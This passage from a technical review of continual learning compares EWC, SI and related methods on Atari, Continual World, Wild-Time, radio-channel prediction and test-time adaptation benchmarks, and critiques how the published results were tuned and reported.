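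The strength of the penalty may partly explain the low scores. Schwarz and colleagues fixed one λ for both versions in tests of this kind, and the lowest value in their Atari search for EWC was 500. A weaker penalty would presumably have brought the scores closer to those of fine-tuning but caused more forgetting. The results therefore show how much protection reduced new learning at one setting, and they don't establish that EWC always halves the score.

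How much protection impairs new learning also depends on how similar the tasks are. In another experiment, agents learned seven three-dimensional mazes and then an eighth. Agents trained with online EWC did better on the eighth maze than agents that learned it from scratch, but not as well as fine-tuned agents. The mazes have much more in common than the Atari games do, and keeping weights near an old solution does less harm when that solution is already a good start on the new task.

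### Twenty tasks for a robot arm

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a faucet and pushing an object. The main sequence runs through all ten twice, with a million training steps on each. The agent knows when the task changes and has a separate output layer for each of the 20 stages, so the setting is task-incremental.

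They measure forward transfer by comparing the whole learning curve with that of a network that learns only the task in question:

forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A is the average success rate during training on the task, and A₀ is the same average for the single-task network. If A₀ is 0.6, an average of 0.7 gives a transfer of 0.25 and an average of 0.5 gives −0.25. A method that learns slowly can therefore score badly, even if it succeeds in the end.

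The next table includes memory aware synapses (MAS) and PackNet, which reserves some weights for each task and freezes them afterwards. The average success just after training is the sum of final success and forgetting.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
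| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

EWC almost eliminated forgetting. Its final success rate was 20 points below PackNet's because it learned the tasks less well initially. Just after training, fine-tuning succeeded on 78% of attempts and EWC on 62%. Protection therefore lowered success on new tasks by about 16 points and reduced forgetting by about 71 points, which is a good tradeoff if old tasks matter.

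Comparing EWC with the uniform penalty is one of the clearest tests of EWC's importance scores. Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each method for the best average success. The two penalties produced the same amount of forgetting, but EWC scored 17 points higher just after training. Its importance scores left the network freer to learn without increasing forgetting.

The robot-arm experiments did not test SI, but they did test MAS, which resembles SI in spreading protection more evenly than EWC does. That difference had almost no effect on image benchmarks. On the robot arm, MAS fell between EWC and the uniform penalty on both success just after training and transfer, as expected if more even protection reduces plasticity. This evidence is only suggestive, because the importance scores may behave differently in these networks, and it does not show how SI would perform.

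Replay did far worse than EWC, the reverse of the results on split MNIST. The learning algorithm may be one reason. It trains two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward they will bring. The agent needs the critic only during training, so Wołczyk and colleagues found it better to protect the actor and let the critic adapt freely to the current task. EWC's result depends on this choice, but replay has to train the critic on old tasks too, and they suspect that this explains its failure.

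Joint training did not set an upper bound on performance here either. It reached 0.51, because tasks with different reward scales compete when an agent learns them together. Rescaling the rewards raised this to 0.65.

The benchmark uses the first version of Meta-World, a collection of tasks. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that some of that version's reward functions had problems, which the second version fixed. All the methods used the same rewards, so these problems are more likely to affect the exact figures than the large differences between methods.

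### Losing plasticity without a penalty

Forward transfer fell for every method in the second half of Continual World, even though that half repeats tasks the agent has already learned, which should make learning faster. For fine-tuning, it dropped from 0.32 on the first ten tasks to 0.08 on the second ten. Fine-tuning doesn't penalize weight changes, so such a penalty cannot explain its drop.

Loss of plasticity is one candidate explanation. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024, and Lillo and Cheney summarise several symptoms from their work and others'. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input. A unit whose input is always negative receives no gradient and stops learning, and the share of such units tends to rise over long training. Weights also grow, gradients shrink, and the network has fewer useful directions in which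 to change, but no single mechanism accounts for all cases.

The way the agent explores may also hinder new learning. In Continual World, the agent empties its experience buffer at each new task and starts by taking random actions. Wołczyk and colleagues found that training on the resulting data can hurt performance even when the new task is identical to the old one. Keeping the buffer, or exploring with the current policy, improved transfer.

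To separate the effect of a penalty from that of a long training history, one can compare three networks on the same new task: a new network, one with a long history and no penalty, and one with the same history and a penalty. Schwarz and colleagues' Atari experiments come close to this design. After five earlier games, fine-tuning scored 98% of the single-task reference and EWC scored 54%, so the penalty lowered the score by about 44 percentage points.

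The measured loss from training history was only 2 points, but useful features from earlier games can hide a loss of plasticity. Progress and compress gives a better estimate because its separate network for new games can use features from old ones. After five games, that network scored 27 points lower when reused (101%) than when re-initialised (128%). After one game, reusing it did no harm. The loss from training history therefore grew over the sequence, while the loss from EWC was large from the start. These are rough estimates from four runs per method, and the reused network may also have been a poor starting point for unrelated games.

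Even this comparison does not fully isolate stiffness, since EWC changes the network's training history as well as its current loss. Switching off the penalty just before a new task would be a more direct test. If learning recovers at once, the penalty was slowing it, but if learning stays slow, the network itself has lost plasticity.

Lillo and Cheney show how much the network's design can affect performance without any penalty. They trained agents to move four simulated bodies, cycling through them three times, and normalised the rewards near the end of the last cycle to a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with ReLUs scored 0.16, while those with a new unit that keeps a small gradient for negative inputs scored 0.39. These scores measure late performance rather than decline, so part of the gain could come from the new unit learning these tasks better from the outset.

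EWC was tested only on image sequences and scored on learning new tasks, with no credit for remembering old ones. In two of the sequences, each task gives the same images new random labels for the network to memorise. "5+1 CIFAR" alternates between five-class and one-class tasks, and Continual ImageNet presents a new pair of classes in each task. The table compares EWC with a uniform penalty that pulls weights towards their random initial values and with resetting units that have become inactive. Leaky ReLUs keep a gradient for negative inputs. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over five runs.

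| Sequence | ReLU: initial anchor | ReLU: resets | ReLU: EWC | Leaky: initial anchor | Leaky: resets | Leaky: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 93.4 | 85.7 | 53.9 | 91.6 | 89.4 | 58.4 |
| Random-label MNIST | 100.0 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 22.8 |
| Random-label CIFAR | 93.7 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5+1 CIFAR | 47.5 | 31.8 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 33.2 | 23.4 |
| Continual ImageNet | 85.6 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 |

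EWC never outperformed both alternatives. The initial anchor is also a quadratic penalty, but it pulls the weights back towards a state from which the network could learn easily, while EWC holds them near solutions to old tasks. A penalty therefore need not reduce plasticity if it anchors the weights to a suitable point, although the two methods also used very different penalty strengths.

The size of EWC's disadvantage is less reliable. Lillo and Cheney tried λ at 10, 50 and 200, and the lowest value, 10, worked best in 60 of the 85 combinations of unit type and sequence. The networks would probably have learned more with a weaker penalty. They also used a decay factor of 1, so on permuted MNIST the importance scores accumulated over 500 tasks without decaying.

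They also report results without any intervention, such as 78.9% for ReLUs on permuted MNIST, and describe all the figures as accuracy averaged over all of training. That description can't be right for the table above, because the first guesses on random labels are no better than chance, and an average that includes them can't reach exactly 100%. The figures for the three interventions probably measure accuracy later in training, so they can be compared with one another but not with the results for no intervention.

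### When the environment drifts

Switching to a new Atari game requires different behaviour immediately. When the environment drifts gradually, a recent policy is still nearly right, so protection may hinder new learning less or even help it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* tested this with four simulated bodies whose mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave. It also used an environment with slippery floors, where the chance that a random action replaced the agent's choice drifted between 0 and 45%.

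The experiments compared online EWC, with λ set to 25, with two ways of restoring plasticity: adding a fresh last layer halfway through training, and regularly resetting the units that contributed least. EWC earned higher rewards than both, and a third approach, synaptic consolidation, did better still. Synaptic consolidation links the current weights to a chain of slower-moving copies, which pull them back towards their longer-term values. It is unrelated to SI's importance scores, despite the similar name.

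The paper concludes from these results that the agents suffered mainly from too little stability, not too little plasticity. The evidence is indirect because the experiments did not measure plasticity. They showed that resets generally failed to beat an unmodified agent on the simulated bodies. But training on each body lasted only two million steps, and resets cannot help much if the network has not yet lost plasticity. The results show that resetting was the wrong remedy here, but they do not rule out that plasticity would matter over a longer run.

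Lack of capacity does not seem to explain the results. Larger networks, including those with EWC, did not consistently outperform smaller ones or match the best method, which applied synaptic consolidation to the agent's predictions of future features instead of its estimates of reward.

The drift also favoured agents that retained old behaviour, because the body masses followed a wave and kept returning to similar values. These agents could reuse that behaviour, much as the maze agents could. The paper also tests drift with no regular cycle, but those tests compare resets with synaptic consolidation and leave out EWC. It is therefore unclear whether EWC still helps when old conditions rarely return.

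## Benchmarks of labelled data that change over time

A network trained on each year's photographs in turn may need to stay accurate on past years or do well on the next one. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes preserving performance on past domains as the central difficulty of domain-incremental learning, which is the problem EWC and SI address. Wild-Time, a widely used benchmark of naturally drifting data, instead measures performance on future data. CLEAR, the benchmark with the changing photographs of cameras, measures both, because Lin and colleagues test the network on every period after each stage of training.

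### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected five datasets whose examples carry dates and defined six tasks on them.

| Task | What the network predicts | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Whether a US high-school portrait has the label male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| Satellite | Which of 62 kinds of land use an image shows | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
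| Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Mortality | Whether a patient dies during a hospital stay | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| News | Which of 11 HuffPost sections a headline belongs to | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| Papers | Which of 172 arXiv subject categories a paper's title belongs to | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

The main evaluation uses the fixed split in the table. A second, streaming evaluation updates the network at every time step and tests it on the next several, such as the next ten years of portraits or the next three years of headlines. Neither evaluation scores how well a method remembers old data.

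Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% from familiar to future data, but their figures for ordinary training show an average drop of 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. They chose each split date to make the drop as large as possible, so its size does not indicate how fast such data usually drift.

The next table gives performance on the future years, with standard deviations over three runs. Ordinary training mixes all the training years together, so it is joint training on the past. The other three methods train on the years in order. The mortality figures are the chance, in per cent, that the network ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing gives 50. The other figures are accuracies.

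| Task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 82.0 ± 1.5 | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 78.7 ± 3.8 | 79.5 ± 6.2 |
| Satellite | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 44.3 ± 1.0 | 54.1 ± 0.3 |
| Readmission | 62.2 ± 3.7 | 66.4 ± 0.1 | 62.6 ± 3.3 | 61.3 ± 3.5 |
| Mortality | 63.4 ± 1.9 | 62.1 ± 1.5 | 61.8 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 9.0 |
| News | 69.6 ± 0.1 | 69.4 ± 1.0 | 70.5 ± 0.3 | 70.4 ± 1.2 |
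| Papers | 50.3 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 0.1 | 50.2 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 1.0 |

Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods and found none consistently more robust than ordinary training. The large differences in this table are between training in order and training on everything at once. Training in order scores about ten points lower on satellite images and on mortality, but more than four points higher on paper titles, where the most recent years probably predict the next ones best. EWC and SI mostly score close to fine-tuning. The main exception is EWC on readmission, where it scores four points higher and varies much less between runs.

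Yao and colleagues explain the result by noting that most continual learning methods aim to prevent forgetting, while Wild-Time tests performance on later data. A more basic reason to expect the result is that an ideal EWC penalty reproduces joint training on past data. In the fixed split, this is the same as ordinary training, so EWC can beat that baseline only by giving recent years more weight. A strong penalty works against this because it makes the weights lag behind a moving optimum.

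### What Wild-Time suggests about forgetting

The fixed split also allows a rough check on forgetting. Yao and colleagues held out some examples from every training year and measured the average score on them. For a network that learned the years in order, this score is its average final performance across all the years it trained on.

| Task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
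| Yearbook | 95.4 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Satellite | 47.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 58.1 |
| Readmission | 69.7 | 77.8 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Mortality | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| News | 76.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Papers | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 53.8 |

On four of the tasks, fine-tuning comes within three points of joint training, so a penalty had little forgetting to prevent. On split MNIST, by contrast, fine-tuning loses most of what it learned in two of the three settings. When neighbouring years look alike and the labels keep their meaning, training on the new year also reinforces much of what the network learned from the old one. The hospital data offer even less opportunity for forgetting, because the training years form only two blocks, with a single boundary between them.

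On satellite images, the gap is ten points, and neither penalty narrows it. The network may have learned less rather than forgotten more, since it trains for a limited number of steps on each year. The penalties may also have been too weak to have an effect. Yao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 on every task except mortality, where it was 1, and c to 0.1 on all six. They report tuning each method by grid search but also describe these values as defaults. They adapted code from van de Ven and Tolias, who needed a far larger λ than usual on split MNIST.

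A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that SI's penalty was weak. When Yao and colleagues trained on 30% of the data, fine-tuning and SI had identical averages and standard deviations, to two decimal places, on both hospital tasks. Unless someone copied a row by mistake, SI's penalty had no visible effect on training there. Wild-Time therefore shows that these two methods, at these strengths, did not help with future data, but it leaves open how well they prevent forgetting when the data drift naturally.

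### Later results on the same data

In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) re-ran part of Wild-Time's streaming evaluation with the official code. They argue that lower accuracy on later years can mean either that the network failed to adapt or that the later data are harder. To separate the two, they divide a network's accuracy on later years by the accuracy the same method reaches once it has trained on those years. A ratio near 100% means the older network does almost as well as an updated one.

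| Task and method | Same year | Later years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, fine-tuning | 95.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Yearbook, EWC | 95.2% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Yearbook, SI | 93.8% | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| Yearbook, ordinary training | 94.7% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Satellite, fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% |
| Satellite, SI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% |
| Satellite, ordinary training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% |

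Ordinary training here means training a separate network for each year. EWC again performs almost the same as fine-tuning. On satellite images, SI is less accurate than fine-tuning on both the same year and later ones, although Iovine and colleagues interpret its higher ratio as a sign of robustness. Dividing by a method's own accuracy favours methods that learn each new year less well, so the ratio should be reported with the raw accuracy.

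Yao and colleagues had concluded that harder data did not cause the drop. When they mixed examples from all years into training, average accuracy on the later portraits rose to 94.6%, which recovers about 15 of the 18 points that ordinary training loses. But accuracy in the worst year was only 78.6%. Both views therefore seem partly right, since drift explains most of the average drop on Yearbook, but a few years are difficult even for a network that has trained on them.

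Doing better on future data may require assumptions about how the data change. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tried to predict weights that would work well on future data from a series of saved networks, either by averaging their weights or by extrapolating the direction in which the weights had moved. On news, paper categories, satellite images and yearbook portraits, none of these methods consistently beat the latest network. The paper did not test EWC or SI, but the averaging result is relevant because a quadratic penalty with equal importance scores also produces an average of past solutions.

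Old data can still be useful if some examples count more than others. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds a fine-tuning step that reweights past examples, which improved accuracy on Yearbook for most of the Wild-Time methods. This step requires keeping the examples, which EWC and SI are meant to avoid.

### Benchmarks that test past domains

CORe50 is a set of videos of 50 household objects, filmed in sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. In its domain-incremental version, a network learns the sessions in turn and must still recognise the objects in earlier ones. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and Kavehei, 2025) uses it to test a network with two-valued weights that switches on different units for different inputs. The switching mechanism raised accuracy by about 10 points on domain-incremental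 split MNIST but by only 1.5 on CORe50. The result concerns a different kind of method, but it suggests that gains on artificial domains may not carry over to natural ones.

*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* criticises EWC and similar methods for estimating weight importance globally instead of measuring which concepts are drifting. Suppose the vocabulary of technology headlines changes every year while that of sports headlines stays the same. EWC protects the weights used for both according to how much they mattered in the past, so it restricts some weights that the network should change for next year's headlines. The criticism therefore applies mainly when the goal is future accuracy or when the network has little spare capacity.

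### Predicting radio channels

In mobile networks, a user can leave one environment and later return to it, so performance in both old and new environments matters. A radio channel is the set of numbers that describes how a signal changes between each transmitting and each receiving antenna. Measurements of it quickly go out of date. At 28 GHz, a moving user's channel can change within 0.3 milliseconds, while the 5G standard leaves at least 2 milliseconds between measurements. A network can instead predict the next channel from the last few measurements.

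Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Prediction Under Network Distribution Shift Using Continual Learning-Based Loss Regularization*, compared EWC and SI on this problem. They used three urban scenarios (compact, dense and standard) as tasks and tested LSTMs, GRUs and transformers. They measured error as the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the true channel. They tuned the regularization strength of both methods between 0.1 and 1, and SI's damping between 0.000001 and 0.001, using held-out data from one type of urban scenario.

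When the signal was much stronger than the noise, EWC lowered the error by 0.8 to 1.4 decibels (17% to 28%). SI's advantage was clearest in the compact scenario, where it lowered the error by 1.7 to 1.8 decibels, or about a third. In the other two scenarios, SI lowered it by 0.8 to 1.4 decibels.

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that SI is more robust because it accumulates importance scores throughout training, while noisy gradients can make EWC's Fisher information unreliable. This explanation is doubtful. Their version of SI sums squared batch gradients multiplied by the learning rate. Benzing showed that noise inflates such a sum and that the sum is close to a Fisher estimate. EWC's scores in this study average squared gradients over the whole dataset at fixed weights, which should make them less noisy than SI's.

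SI's lead could come from a stronger penalty. Suppose that a weight's squared gradient averages 0.0001, training takes 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and the weight moves by 0.05. EWC's score is 0.0001. SI's sum is 0.001, and dividing it by the squared movement gives 0.4, which is 4,000 times EWC's score. Searching the same range of strengths for both methods would then give SI a much stronger penalty. If EWC's best strength were above 1, the search could not have found it.

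It is also unclear which weights SI's penalty was anchored to. The text describes the usual choice, the weights at the start of the current task, but the printed algorithm sets the anchor to the random initial weights and never updates it. Anchored there, the penalty would pull the network back towards an untrained state, so any benefit would come from general regularisation and not from protecting earlier learning.

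Mohsin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, or separate errors for old and new scenarios. They mention a limited replay memory in one place and prediction without replay in another. The study supports trying a penalty on this problem, but its comparison of SI and EWC would need a wider search over penalty strengths, repeated runs, and errors for each scenario before and after later training.

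### When nothing marks a new task

In the channel study, the program updates the importance scores when the scenario changes. Gradual drift has no such boundary, so the program needs another rule for when to update the scores and move the anchor.

The simplest remedy is to update at fixed intervals, such as once a year. Wild-Time does this by treating each time stamp as a step. The interval then becomes another setting, which changes the effect of all the others. If EWC averages squared gradients over each interval's data and adds up the results, monthly updates give a total 12 times as large as yearly ones for the same data. A decay factor of 0.95 keeps 95% of an old score after a year if updates are yearly, but only 54% if they are monthly.

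SI can be even more sensitive to how often the program updates. Suppose a weight moves steadily by Δ over a year and contributes ω to the drop in the loss. With one update and no damping, its score is ω/Δ². With monthly updates, each month contributes ω/12 over a distance of Δ/12, for a score of 12ω/Δ², and the 12 scores add up to 144ω/Δ². Strong damping (a large ξ) removes this effect because each month then adds about ω/(12ξ), for a total of about ω/ξ however often the program updates.

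Some of these distortions are easy to correct by weighting each Fisher by its number of examples and setting the decay per year instead of per update. But rescaling does not prevent the forgetting that long intervals allow. The penalty does not protect what the network has newly learned until the next update, so with yearly updates the network can forget what it learned in January by December.

### Detecting a change

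A program can instead look for changes in the data. ADWIN, a standard method that Iovine and colleagues mention, keeps a window of recent measurements, such as prediction errors. When the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. EWC or SI could then update its scores.

This works best for sudden changes. Iovine and colleagues use a related statistic to measure how long a network stays valid after training stops. Each year, they take the change in accuracy since training, subtract a small tolerance, and add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. They report drift when the total passes a threshold, which they set at 0.15 for satellite images.

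With a tolerance of one percentage point, a sudden and lasting drop of seven points would cross this threshold in the third year. A loss of one point per year would cross it only in the seventh, when the network had already lost the same seven points. A detector this slow would also trigger the update late, after the network has trained on years of changed data and its weights are no longer a good anchor for the old distribution.

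A network that keeps learning may follow a slow drift so well that its errors never rise, even while it forgets the older data. Monitoring a frozen copy reveals the drift, since the copy's errors rise as the data move away from what it learned. Saving the weights at regular intervals would also let the program go back to an anchor from before the change.

### Running several learners at once

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single boundary by running several copies of a learner that start at different times. Some copies cover long stretches of the stream and others short ones. The method sets aside part of each batch to estimate each copy's current accuracy, then either uses the best copy or combines them all, with more weight on the accurate ones.

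The schedule ensures that, after a change, at least one active copy has trained only on the new distribution and has seen at least a quarter of the data since the change. The number of copies grows logarithmically with the stream's length. Baby and colleagues applied the method to three Wild-Time tasks and measured accuracy on each new time step before training on it. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, over running each learner once from the start.

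| Learner | Satellite | News | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.83 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| EWC | 2.20 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| SI | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The gains are consistent but small, and about the same with and without a penalty, so they probably come from restarting and combining networks rather than from giving EWC or SI better boundaries. A restarted copy discards its old scores and weights, so this remedy helps with the next time step but does little for remembering past ones. It also needs memory for several networks and the held-out examples.

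### Accumulating importance continuously

SI already gathers information at every training step, so it could update its scores at every step too, but this makes it hard to decide how the anchor should move. If the anchor never moves, the penalty pulls the network towards increasingly outdated weights. If it moves to the current weights before every gradient step, the distance in the penalty is always zero and the penalty has no effect. The anchor could instead follow the weights slowly, but someone would have to choose how slowly, much like choosing an update interval. MESU, the method of Bonnet and colleagues that treats every batch as a new task, avoids this choice by turning importance into a separate learning rate for each weight.

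*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning* (Sawada and Tani, 2026) tested SI with a fixed anchor. A person guided a robot's two arms through three repeated movements, and a recurrent network learned to predict and generate them. The network started from random weights and updated them 20 times a second, with no signal that the movement had changed. It trained on a window of the last 500 updates, or 25 seconds.

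The comparison with SI used ten streams assembled from recordings, each equivalent to five minutes of teaching. One cycle of a movement took about 52 updates, and after each cycle the stream switched to another movement with 20% probability. At regular points, Sawada and Tani let the network run on its own output and checked which movements it produced. Coverage is the share of these runs that contained all three movements. Retention is how often a run contained a movement that had been absent from the window.

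At every step, their version of SI updates two sums for each weight:

A ← γA − gδ

B ← B + δ²

g is the gradient and δ is the change in the weight. The importance score is A/(B + ξ), with γ = 0.999999 and ξ = 0.000001. The anchor stays at the random initial weights.

| Method | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| SI, c = 0.00001 | 28.8% | 0.4% |
| Lower constant learning rate | 12.5% | 0.2% |
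| Learning rate that depends on prediction error | 45.9% | 23.1% |

The SI row gives results for the strength with the highest coverage. No strength up to 0.0001 gave retention above 0.4%. At 0.001, coverage fell to zero and 92% of the movements the network produced were unrecognisable, and at 0.01 and above, all were. SI's apparent gain in coverage over a constant learning rate is uncertain, because Sawada and Tani ran SI from one network initialisation and the other methods in the table from five.

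The fixed anchor is enough to explain SI's failure. The penalty pulls the most important weights back towards their initial values, which were set before the network had learned any of the movements. Raising c strengthens this pull, so it should destroy learning without improving retention, as it did.

The denominator is also different. SI normally divides by the squared distance between a weight's start and end values, while B sums the squares of the individual steps. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, each step is δ = −ηg. A then sums ηg² and B sums η²g², so without decay or damping every weight gets the same score, 1/η. The study used Adam, which probably restores some differences between weights. Sawada and Tani rightly limit their conclusion to this implementation, which shares little with ordinary SI beyond the running sum.

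Their own method adjusts the learning rate of the whole network instead of scoring individual weights. It measures how poorly the network fits the last 500 updates, then raises the learning rate when the mismatch is large and reduces it almost to zero when the mismatch is small. Once the network has learned the current movement, it mostly stops changing, so further repetitions cannot overwrite the other movements.

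The timing of these changes matters more than the average amount of learning. The lower constant rate in the table matches the method's average but gives almost no retention. Using the same learning rates in random order gave 0.5% retention. Protection slightly reduced precision, as the average hand-position error was 40 millimetres, compared with 36 under a constant learning rate.

Three distinct, recurring movements are a favourable case for this method. Under slow drift, the mismatch might stay too small to raise the learning rate, and the network would fall behind until its errors grew. The right thresholds also depend on the problem. In a simpler version with a single threshold, setting it too high almost completely prevented learning.

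The same signal could supply the boundaries that SI lacks. The learning rate drops when the network predicts the recent data well, which is a sensible time to add up the scores and move the anchor. In these experiments, the method switched between high and low learning rates about 54 times per session, so the rate dropped about 27 times. The movement in the streams changed about 23 times on average. The drops may not have coincided with the changes in movement, but the totals are similar enough to make combining this signal with SI worth testing.

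## Adapting to a stream of unlabelled, changing domains

A deployed network often receives unlabelled data that changes over time. For example, a car may drive from sunshine into fog, or dust may slowly build up on its camera lens. In continual test-time adaptation, a network trained on labelled source data receives unlabelled images from a series of changing conditions, called target domains. It predicts the labels of each batch and updates its weights on that batch before receiving the next. This is domain-incremental learning without labels, and the network gets no signal when the domain changes.

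The people running the network usually have its weights but not its training data. They can still use EWC, because computing the Fisher information requires only the trained network and some suitable images. SI would need a record of how the weights moved during the original training, which published networks rarely include.

### How confidence turns into collapse

The usual training signal comes from Tent, a 2021 method that makes the network's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy:

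H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and a single logit z, a gradient step changes the logit by ηzp(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. This change has the same sign as z, so it always raises the probability of the class that is already more likely. If a wrong class has a probability of 60%, the update raises that probability.

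Tent helps as long as most confident predictions are right. But each wrong update makes later predictions slightly worse, and the network then trains on those predictions. The network can also reach low entropy by giving almost every image one of the same few labels. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted network.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) ran Tent on CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption in turn, such as noise, blur and fog. Tent's error rate rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. A network that kept its weights and only recalculated its normalisation statistics for each batch had error rates of 42.1% and 41.2% on the same two corruptions, so harder images do not explain Tent's decline.

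Collapse does not require a deep network or a changing domain. Press and colleagues reproduced it with a normalisation layer and a linear classifier on two clouds of points. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With stronger noise, roughly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, accuracy rose at first, then fell as training moved the weights past the good solution to one that used the noise to make confident, wrong predictions.

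### A Fisher penalty without labels

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) add an EWC penalty to this kind of training. Their method, EATA, computes the importance scores once, before adaptation starts. It takes a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the source data, treats the network's most likely class for each image as the label, and averages the squared gradients of the resulting loss. They used 2,000 images, but 300 were enough for stable results.

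Niu and colleagues present these pseudo-labels as a way to estimate the Fisher without labels, but the true Fisher doesn't need labels either. Always using the most likely class as the label makes the log-likelihood gradients smaller when the network is confident, which may partly explain why EATA uses a regularization strength of 2,000 on ImageNet. Niu and colleagues chose that value to make the two parts of the loss similar in size, and they used 1 on CIFAR-10.

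EATA updates only the learned scales and shifts in batch normalisation layers, about 53,000 of the 25.5 million weights in a ResNet-50, a standard image network. These layers rescale each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch, then multiply it by the learned scale and add the learned shift. EATA freezes the other weights, so much of its stability comes from freezing rather than from the penalty.

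The full loss for an image x is

L(θ) = S(x) H(x) + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The anchor θ⁰ is the source network's weights. The anchor and the scores stay fixed, so the penalty's strength is constant throughout the stream and there is no decay factor to choose.

The factor S(x) removes unreliable images. It is zero if the prediction's entropy H exceeds 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, this threshold is 2.76. Below it, S(x) = exp(2.76 − H), so an image with an entropy of 0.76 counts 7.4 times as much as one at the threshold. EATA also skips images whose predictions are too similar to a running average of earlier predictions. EATA cannot detect confident mistakes, so it gives them a high weight.

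On severe Gaussian noise, dropping high-entropy images lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Skipping similar images as well lowered it to 65.0%, with 62% fewer images used for updates than under Tent. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, is about as accurate as EATA on single corruptions, so the filters account for most of EATA's advantage over Tent there. The penalty matters mainly for stability.

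Niu and colleagues tested stability on 15 corruptions in turn without resetting the network. Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards zero after three corruptions, while EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level. Each network could readapt to the clean images during this test, so the results show that EATA could recover its source performance, not that it maintained it throughout. On a shuffled mixture of all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, EATA reached 26.6% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network and 2.3% for Tent.

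Their ablations vary the filters and the number of images used to compute the scores, but do not include a uniform penalty with the same anchor. The ablations therefore support the penalty as a whole but do not show how much the Fisher weighting adds.

### Averaged teachers and random restoration

Wang and colleagues' method, CoTTA, updates all the weights and does not score them. It trains the network, called the student, to match the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's:

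θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_student

When the source network's prediction for an image has low confidence, the teacher averages its own predictions over altered copies of that image. After each update, CoTTA also restores a random 1% of the student's weights to their source values.

Restoring a random share p of the weights to their source values multiplies each weight's average distance from its source value by 1 − p. A uniform penalty of strength λ multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ηλ at each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Random restoration is therefore a noisy uniform penalty with p = 2ηλ, and it ignores how important each weight is. PETAL, which *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes as building on CoTTA, instead uses the Fisher information to choose which weights to restore.

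CoTTA did well in its original tests. On a street-scene task that cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow, the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones in fog was 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the last. Tent's overlap fell from 69.0% to 61.8%. But the stream contained only 16,000 images.

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue that an averaged teacher only delays collapse. With the usual α of 0.999, the source weights make up half of the teacher after about 700 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their errors on to the next student.

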